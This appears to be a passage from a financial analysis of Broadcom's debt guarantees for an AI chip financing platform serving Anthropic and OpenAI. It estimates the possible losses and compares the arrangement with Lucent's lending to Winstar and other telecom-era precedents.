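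The much larger $370 billion figure comes from Curcuruto's model of what the AI XPV Platform could become. Webull's *Broadcom Plunges 5% as Its AI Boom Faces a $370 Billion Financing*, citing Reuters, describes it as the senior debt the platform could owe by mid-2029, after issuing roughly $150 billion in 2027 alone. Wallstreetcn calls it Broadcom's maximum exposure under its guarantees. The two descriptions are consistent if Broadcom guarantees all the senior debt; in June it guaranteed nearly all. Either way, the figure is what the vehicles might owe, not Broadcom's current debt or a forecast of its losses.

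The estimate assumes that the platform finances 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, at 2 gigawatts a quarter, which is roughly the platform's stated goal. Tan's forecasts for the two labs add up to about 22 gigawatts by the end of 2028, with 16 for Anthropic and a little over 6 for OpenAI. The platform could therefore finance almost all the Broadcom chips that the two labs plan to use.

The June and October deals were both for Anthropic, so Broadcom's support for OpenAI is still only planned. Thuener said future deals would be tailored to each lab, and that Broadcom might provide "modest" guarantees where necessary, which it considers low risk because the labs' profits are improving and the chips hold their value. But profits and chip values would both fall in a slump, and the $29 billion guarantee on the first deal is modest only compared with what Broadcom expects to sell.

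Adding OpenAI would protect Broadcom against some kinds of failure. If Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI, for example, OpenAI would have more money to pay its own rent. Having both tenants would help much less if demand for AI fell everywhere. OpenAI's racks might also be harder to rent to someone else, because Broadcom developed their chip, Jalapeño, specifically for OpenAI, whereas Google already runs huge numbers of TPUs. Tan says Jalapeño can run other labs' models, but those labs would still have to adapt their software to it and might not do so unless the rent was very low.

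In Curcuruto's model, Broadcom would lose about $42 billion if every tenant defaulted when the guarantees were at their largest. The match with the $42 billion limit on the notes is a coincidence. If a quarter of the debt defaulted, the loss would be $10.5 billion. Bank of America calls a 100 percent default rate unrealistic and notes that Broadcom should have about $85 billion of free cash flow left after dividends in 2027.

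The 25 percent case may also be less typical than it sounds, because the platform may have only two large tenants. If they share it in proportion to Tan's forecasts, about 28 percent of the debt would default if only OpenAI failed, and about 72 percent if only Anthropic failed. Using Curcuruto's prices, the loss from Anthropic's failure would be about $30 billion.

Those prices are harder to believe when both labs fail. In the model, the senior lenders recover about $328 billion of their $370 billion by selling used racks. They would have to find buyers for up to 20 gigawatts of chips just after the two main customers had failed. If they recovered half as much, Broadcom would owe them about $206 billion rather than the $42 billion in the model. This case is very unlikely, but it shows that multiplying a fixed loss by the share of tenants that default can understate the danger, because prices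 would fall further as more racks came up for sale.

The $370 billion estimate may also be too high. Curcuruto made it before the October deal, when the only example was the June vehicle, which borrows nearly $30 billion of senior debt for each gigawatt. The October vehicle pays only for Broadcom's chips and networking equipment. If it supplies the full 5 gigawatts that Anthropic plans for 2027, it needs less than $9 billion of senior debt per gigawatt. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would require about $174 billion before any repayments. That total is far from certain, because it would be about $435 billion if the vehicle supplies only 2 gigawatts.

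The October deal was also smaller than the one the companies had discussed in August. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the talks covered $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and about $30 billion of junior debt, for Anthropic and other companies. Broadcom may have left financing for the other companies to a later deal.

### What ratings and market prices suggest

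Broadcom's credit ratings are A3 from Moody's and A− from the two other main agencies, comfortably within investment grade. According to Wallstreetcn, all three agencies had positive outlooks in August, meaning they considered an upgrade more likely than a downgrade. Bank of America said in a note that the financing platform put those outlooks at risk. In the same note, the bank downgraded its own recommendation on Broadcom's bonds from buy to neutral, which didn't affect the agencies' ratings.

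Moody's is mainly concerned about how quickly the guarantees could accumulate. It called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that risk would rise if the company supported several deals in a short time, KSL reported in October. Broadcom had supported two in less than five months.

S&P was initially inclined to treat the guarantees as debt, according to Bank of America. Counting the ceilings on both vehicles in full would add about $72.5 billion to Broadcom's $59.4 billion of actual debt. S&P might eventually estimate the loss under different scenarios instead, which would produce a smaller number in most cases.

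S&P was more lenient with Meta, which guaranteed the residual value of a data centre financed with the investment firm Blue Owl. According to the capital-markets publication IFR, S&P added nothing to Meta's debt because an independent appraisal valued the data centre well above the guaranteed amount. The October vehicle starts with a similar margin, since senior debt covers only 69 percent of its financing. But chips may lose half their value in two or three years, while a building can hold its value for decades, so S&P has good reason to be stricter with Broadcom.

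*AI Credit*, an analysis by the rating agency KBRA, argues that credit quality in this kind of financing depends less on the hardware than on how reliably the wider business generates cash. That makes Anthropic's sales a better early warning of losses on Broadcom's guarantees than the resale price of TPUs, which matters most after Anthropic has stopped paying.

Bond investors have charged Broadcom somewhat more since the platform began. Between early June and August 10, the spread on its bonds, the extra yield they pay over US government debt, widened by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points relative to other A-rated chip companies. By then, the spread was 1.05 points on Broadcom's bonds maturing in 2036 and 1.18 points on those maturing in 2056. These spreads were 0.3 to 0.45 points above those of Texas Instruments and Qualcomm, which depend less on AI.

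If investors expect to lose 60 percent of their money in a default, they need 0.6 points of additional yield for each percentage point added to the annual chance of default. By this rough calculation, a widening of 0.2 to 0.3 points implies an increase of about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points in that chance. The true increase is probably smaller, because investors also want compensation for uncertainty.

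Hedging may have pushed the spreads up as well. The buyer of a credit default swap pays a regular fee and receives compensation if a company defaults on its debt. Bank of America thinks some investors may buy swaps on Broadcom to hedge against losses on the platform, which would raise the price of the swaps and put pressure on Broadcom's ordinary bonds. The direct cost to Broadcom is small for now. Its $59.6 billion of fixed-rate debt has an average of 7.4 years left to run at about 4 percent interest, so wider spreads affect only new borrowing.

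The terms of the June vehicle's senior debt are weak evidence of how lenders view Anthropic, because Broadcom's backstop earned that debt its investment-grade ratings, according to Bloomberg. The 8.5 percent rate on the vehicle's unguaranteed junior debt is better evidence, and lenders would charge more if they expected Anthropic to fail.

Broadcom's shares fell more than 5 percent during the day that Reuters reported the $370 billion estimate, according to Webull. They rose 4.2 percent after the October financing, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom Arranges $63 Billion Financing for Anthropic Chip Access* (2026), which cites Fortune, though other AI shares were also rising that day. Shareholders may have welcomed the October deal because it gave Anthropic the money to take delivery of chips that would earn Broadcom a large profit. Bondholders get the same interest however many chips Broadcom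 sells, so they have more reason to focus on the guarantee.

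## How far the telecom comparison holds

Critics of AI vendor financing often point out that telephone equipment makers lost billions of dollars around 2000 on customers whose purchases they had financed. *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) compares Nvidia's deals with those of Lucent Technologies, then the largest American equipment maker. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, has instead compared Nvidia to Cisco, which made the routers that direct internet traffic (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*).

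The reasoning behind such comparisons goes roughly like this:

1. In the late 1990s, supplier credit created orders that end demand could not support, and those orders then collapsed.
2. Credit from AI suppliers is alike in the respects that mattered.
3. A similar collapse is therefore likely.

The telecom precedent alone can't make the conclusion very likely. Makers of cars and tractors have lent to their customers for generations without anything like the telecom bust. The strength of the comparison depends on which features of the telecom loans caused the damage and whether Broadcom's support for Anthropic shares them.

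### Lending to the new carriers

In 1996 the United States opened local telephone service to competition, and many new carriers set out to build networks. A carrier has to build at least part of its network before anyone can subscribe, so these companies needed equipment most when they had the least revenue. Lucent, which AT&T spun off that year, lent them money to buy its products. So did Cisco and Nortel, Lucent's Canadian rival.

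At Lucent, the sales staff had more say over this lending than the finance staff did. Treasury & Risk (2002) reports that the company's new treasurer, Martina Hund-Mejean, found salespeople closing unprofitable deals and ignoring warnings about customers' credit. If a customer couldn't pay, they offered enough Lucent-backed financing to keep revenue growing at the double-digit rate Wall Street liked. Lucent used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last three months of 2000. Hund-Mejean had some reason to make the old arrangements look bad, but a court later made similar findings about one of Lucent's customers.

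Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer financing in the fiscal year ending September 2001, and another $1.3 billion in fiscal 2002. Most of this came from the financing programme, and the rest covered ordinary unpaid bills. In fiscal 2003 Lucent recovered a net $223 million, mainly by settling debts it had already written down to nothing. That puts the net cost at about $3.3 billion.

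The Register's *$8.8bn loss but Lucent predicts return to profit in 2002* (2001) reports that Lucent's revenue fell 26 percent to $21.3 billion in fiscal 2001, which implies about $28.8 billion in fiscal 2000. The credit losses came to about 11 percent of revenue in fiscal 2000, before the decline. By January 2002, Lucent's managers were telling investors that they now treated vendor financing as a scarce resource.

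### Winstar

Winstar Communications sold telephone service and was building a worldwide broadband network. In October 1998, Lucent gave it a $2 billion credit line, secured by almost everything Winstar owned. Winstar had to buy 65 percent of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70 percent after that, or pay surcharges of up to $3 million a year. Lucent never collected the surcharges. A 21-day trial in bankruptcy court revealed that it had more effective ways of getting orders. Sloviter (2009) reviewed the findings for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *In re Winstar Communications, Inc*.

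Some of the money Lucent lent Winstar went back to Winstar. Lucent had agreed to build Winstar's network but lacked the skills, so it hired a Winstar subsidiary as its subcontractor. Winstar borrowed from Lucent to pay Lucent for the work, and Lucent then paid the subsidiary, which received about $325 million between January 1999 and October 2000. Winstar liked the accounting benefits, but Lucent disliked the arrangement because it had too little control over the work to count it as revenue.

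In May 2000 Winstar repaid everything it had borrowed from Lucent, about $1.2 billion. The repayment would have made the loan look like a success at the time, although the money came from banks, bondholders and shareholders rather than from Winstar's customers. Lucent immediately opened a second $2 billion credit line, under which Winstar could owe up to $1 billion at a time.

Winstar helped Lucent report the good quarterly results it wanted. On average, Winstar bought eight times as much Lucent equipment in the last month of a quarter as in other months. The goods it paid for often never left Lucent's warehouse, and the paperwork sometimes didn't identify them.

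The worst case came in September 2000, the last month of Lucent's fiscal year. Lucent knew that Winstar's executives were "vehement that they are out of money". It first proposed to sell Winstar $25 million of software. Within nine days the proposal had grown about fivefold, and Winstar eventually paid $135 million for software, less than $20 million of which was useful to it. Winstar paid list price, although its contract entitled it to a lower one. So that Winstar could pay, Lucent agreed to give it credits before the money was due, and the two companies dated the credit contracts after the end of the quarter. Lucent in effect funded its own sale, and it booked almost the whole amount as revenue for that quarter.

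Lucent later conceded that this accounting was improper. It revised the revenue it had announced, reported the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission and paid a fine. The software was only about 2 percent of Lucent's revenue that quarter, but a few percent can be enough for a company slightly short of its forecast to meet it.

Winstar agreed to such deals because Lucent kept threatening to stop lending and to stop paying the subsidiary. In September 2000 Lucent objected to about $65 million of the subsidiary's bills and used the dispute to force Winstar into roughly $200 million of purchases at the end of the quarter. These purchases pushed Winstar's debt to Lucent above $500 million, which gave Lucent the right to demand that Winstar refinance it. Doing so would have revealed how weak Winstar was, so Lucent held off while Winstar raised more money.

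On December 7, Winstar received $270 million from private investors and a $200 million loan from Siemens, one of Lucent's competitors. The same day, Winstar sent Lucent $188.2 million of the Siemens money because Lucent had said it would not lend more without the payment. In March 2001, Lucent refused to pay for another $62 million of the subsidiary's work. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on April 18.

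### The Third Circuit's ruling

Winstar's bankruptcy trustee sued to recover the $188.2 million. A trustee can ordinarily recover certain payments that a failing company made to a creditor in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. Winstar had paid Lucent more than four months before filing, which was outside that period. But the period is a year if the creditor was an "insider", a category that includes directors and anyone in control of the company.

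Lucent argued that it had only driven a hard bargain and had never managed Winstar from day to day. Sloviter held that a creditor can be an insider without actual control if the relationship was close and the two sides did not deal as independent parties. A lender doesn't become an insider just by using threats to get its own debt paid, but Lucent went further by making Winstar buy things it didn't need.

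The court ordered Lucent to return the $188.2 million and upheld the trustee's claim to more than $62 million for the subsidiary's work. It also placed Lucent's claims, roughly $900 million, behind those of every other creditor. The trustee took the only secured part of those claims, worth about $21 million. The court sided with Lucent on one point, that the bankruptcy judge could not legally place its claims behind those of some Winstar shareholders as well.

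No evidence suggests that Broadcom has pressed Anthropic to order chips it doesn't want. But Broadcom is Anthropic's supplier and shareholder, and may become its lender too, so the relationship is close enough for the ruling to matter. If Broadcom did press Anthropic into unwanted orders and Anthropic then went bankrupt, a trustee could try to recover payments from the whole previous year. Broadcom's disclosed maximum excludes any such loss. Bankruptcy law protects most routine payments, so rent that Anthropic had paid on the normal schedule would probably be safe, but an early repayment of a note might not be.

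### Capacity swaps

Carriers also traded network capacity with one another. Suppose one has spare fibre under the Atlantic and another has spare fibre under the Pacific. Each sells the other a 20-year right to use some of it for $100 million. Each records $100 million of revenue immediately but spreads the cost of what it bought over 20 years, at $5 million a year. Leaving aside the cost of the fibre it gave up, each reports a $95 million profit in the first year, even though the payments cancel out.

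Qwest and Global Crossing both made trades of this kind. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and Qwest later reversed revenue it had booked from its swaps.

A vendor loan leaves the customer in debt to the vendor. Lucent gave up equipment that had cost money to make, so it had at least some reason to ask whether Winstar could pay. After two carriers swap capacity evenly, neither owes the other anything, so neither has to care whether the other survives. Swaps also didn't directly create equipment orders, though they made demand for capacity look stronger, which may have persuaded investors to fund more networks.

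The published terms do not show Broadcom buying computing capacity from Anthropic in return for Anthropic's chip orders. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity is closer to such a reciprocal deal, because each company could end up selling to the other.

### The borrower

The biggest differences in Broadcom's favour are that Anthropic is a much stronger borrower than Winstar was and has other suppliers. Winstar's executives said they were out of money while they were still buying. Anthropic had about $249 billion after its IPO, annualised revenue of about $67 billion and an adjusted operating profit. It can also get chips from Amazon or Nvidia if Broadcom's terms become unreasonable, whereas Winstar depended on Lucent for both loans and equipment.

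But most of the $249 billion came from investors, as did the $1.2 billion that Winstar repaid in May 2000. If Anthropic paid its 2027 rent from the IPO money, Broadcom would have its cash, but the payment would be no better evidence of demand from end customers than Winstar's was. Revenue is a more useful guide, and Anthropic's is still small relative to its total commitments.

Other lenders' confidence is also weaker evidence than it seems. The investors who lent to the June and October vehicles without Broadcom's support evidently trust Anthropic to pay. But in May 2000 a group of banks agreed to lend Winstar $1.15 billion against its own assets, and Winstar was bankrupt eleven months later.

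### The equipment

Most of the long-distance fibre that carriers laid during the boom carried no traffic when the bust came, but AI chips are scarce. In *Инвестор, предсказавший кризис 2008 года, сравнил ажиотаж вокруг Nvidia с «компьютерным пузырём»*, Darth Sahara (2026) reports that rents have been rising for Nvidia's H100, a three-year-old processor, which would be unlikely if labs had many idle racks. This favours Broadcom, but it is evidence only about chips already running. Nobody yet knows how heavily Anthropic will use the racks due in 2027 and 2028.

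A shortage can also end abruptly. Cisco struggled to get enough components in 2000 and ordered well ahead. In 2001 it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Broadcom probably made its $128 billion of purchase commitments for the same sensible reason, to secure supply, and they expose it to the same risk of write-offs.

Fibre can last for decades, while an AI chip stays competitive for only a few years. A surplus of chips would therefore clear sooner than the surplus of fibre did, which would help suppliers sell the next generation but hurt anyone who had lent against the old chips.

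However, Winstar's experience suggests that age may matter less than demand in determining resale value. Winstar had bought about $244 million of Lucent equipment that later sold for a small fraction of that price, and none of it can have been very old. TPUs should be easier to resell than Winstar's equipment, but this is one more reason to doubt the resale prices in Bank of America's model.

### The lender

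Broadcom is in far better financial health than Lucent was, but it has much more at stake with a single customer. The table uses Lucent's revenue for fiscal 2000 and twice Broadcom's revenue for the second half of fiscal 2026, which is partly a forecast. The Anthropic figure is Broadcom's likely peak exposure, and the $48 billion is the loss in the slump scenario for 2028.

| | Lucent | Broadcom |
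|---|---|---|
| Revenue in a year | $28.8 billion | $128 billion |
| Exposure to one customer | $0.9 billion (Winstar) | $72 billion (Anthropic) |
| As a share of revenue | 3% | 56% |
| Credit losses in a slump | $3.3 billion (actual) | $48 billion (scenario) |
| As a share of revenue | 11% | 38% |
| Cash flow in a recent quarter | −$2.2 billion | +$13.7 billion |

If Broadcom's forecasts are right, its revenue should be much higher by 2028, which would shrink these percentages. But a $48 billion loss would still equal 21 percent of the $230 billion in AI revenue it expects that year, almost twice Lucent's proportion, and a slump would also reduce that revenue.

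Lending to many carriers did little to protect Lucent, because the carriers depended on the same investors and got into trouble together when those investors stopped funding them. Broadcom's reliance on a single borrower therefore matters most if Anthropic fails alone, whereas Lucent could have absorbed the loss of Winstar in a good year. Nvidia has a similar concentration problem, even with customers it doesn't finance. Burry (2026), writing about its accounts in his newsletter, called its customer concentration "off the charts".

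Lucent held its customer loans itself and tried to sell Winstar's in 1999 and 2000. Broadcom is better placed because outside lenders hold the vehicles' debt from the start, but its guarantees leave it with most of the senior lenders' risk. The junior layer protects Broadcom more. Lucent had first claim on the equipment it financed under the second credit line, but that collateral turned out to be worth about 2 cents for each dollar of its claims.

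### Rented mainframes

The vehicles have a closer precedent in the computer leasing companies of the 1960s, which bought machines from manufacturers and rented them to users. Burry reportedly drew this comparison in the autumn of 2026, after Nvidia argued in a slide for investors that its chips hold their value longer than a five-year accelerated write-off implies. He replied with a passage from *The Money Game*, a 1968 book about investing, as Insider Monkey's *Michael Burry Quoted a 1968 Book to Answer Nvidia (NVDA)* also reports. According to Darth Sahara, the investors in that passage call the need for computers practically endless and dismiss questions about how fast to write them off as an older generation's thinking.

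The write-off period largely determined the leasing companies' profits. Suppose a mainframe cost $100 and brought in $25 a year. Its owner would make a profit of $15 a year if it wrote the machine off over ten years, but nothing if it did so over four. The longer write-off periods became hard to defend when IBM brought out a better range of machines in 1970.

Anthropic's lease is safer for the owner than the mainframe leases were. Users could often return a mainframe long before their rent had covered its price, so the leasing company lost money as soon as the machine went out of date. Anthropic has committed to five years of rent, so the price of used chips matters to the June vehicle only if Anthropic defaults, though Broadcom's October support may be broader.

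Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, argues that current rents for older chips weaken Burry's claim that large technology companies are hiding $176 billion of depreciation. These rents do weaken the claim, but rents during a shortage are a poor guide to rents after it ends. Jim Chanos, another sceptical investor, asked why Nvidia doesn't rent out its own chips if they are such good assets to lease. Broadcom would be doing that with any racks it leases directly to Anthropic.

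### Cause or symptom

The argument's first premise may blame vendor loans too much. Lucent's revenue fell by about $7.5 billion in fiscal 2001, but the equipment that Winstar bought and then sold for almost nothing was less than 1 percent of Lucent's revenue in a good year. Lucent probably misused few other customers as badly.

Large companies did most of the industry's spending. Lucent's *Form 10-K* (2001) estimates that about 50 carriers accounted for 70 percent of it in 2001. Their share was probably lower at the height of the boom, before many small carriers ran out of money. But established carriers were also cutting their spending as their growth slowed and capital became harder to raise, and many of them had never needed a supplier's loan.

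Even Winstar got most of its money from sources other than Lucent. By May 2000 it had arranged or raised about $3.7 billion from banks, bondholders and shareholders, three times what it had borrowed from Lucent. Fraud that didn't depend on vendor credit also misled investors. WorldCom, then the second-largest American telephone company, misstated its earnings by about $11 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*.

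On this view, investors expected too much from telecom, and supplier credit was one of several ways their optimism turned into orders. Lucent's accounts fit this fairly well, since the company would have had to shrink even if every borrower had paid. In fiscal 2001 it recorded $10.2 billion of restructuring charges and write-downs, almost five times what it set aside for bad debts and customer loans.

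Still, the loans made things worse. Lucent's credit kept Winstar buying in September 2000, when it had no money and no use for the goods. Lucent also held back its refinancing notice, which helped draw in $470 million from Siemens and the private investors, who might have kept their money if they had known how weak Winstar was. So a weaker form of the first premise is defensible: supplier credit added orders late in a boom that had other causes, and hid how weak some buyers were.

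That weaker premise doesn't support predicting a similar collapse. If demand for AI computing fell short, the more likely cause would be that users spent too little or that investors stopped covering the difference, and either could happen to a lab that no supplier had financed. Broadcom's credit would affect how long Broadcom's orders kept rising after end demand slowed, and how much of the loss the company bore.

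So far, Broadcom has backed a customer that other investors are eager to fund. Lucent did its most damaging business with Winstar when Winstar was desperate for cash. The comparison with Lucent would become much stronger if Broadcom began accepting notes or guaranteeing a larger share of the debt just as other investors were pulling back from Anthropic.
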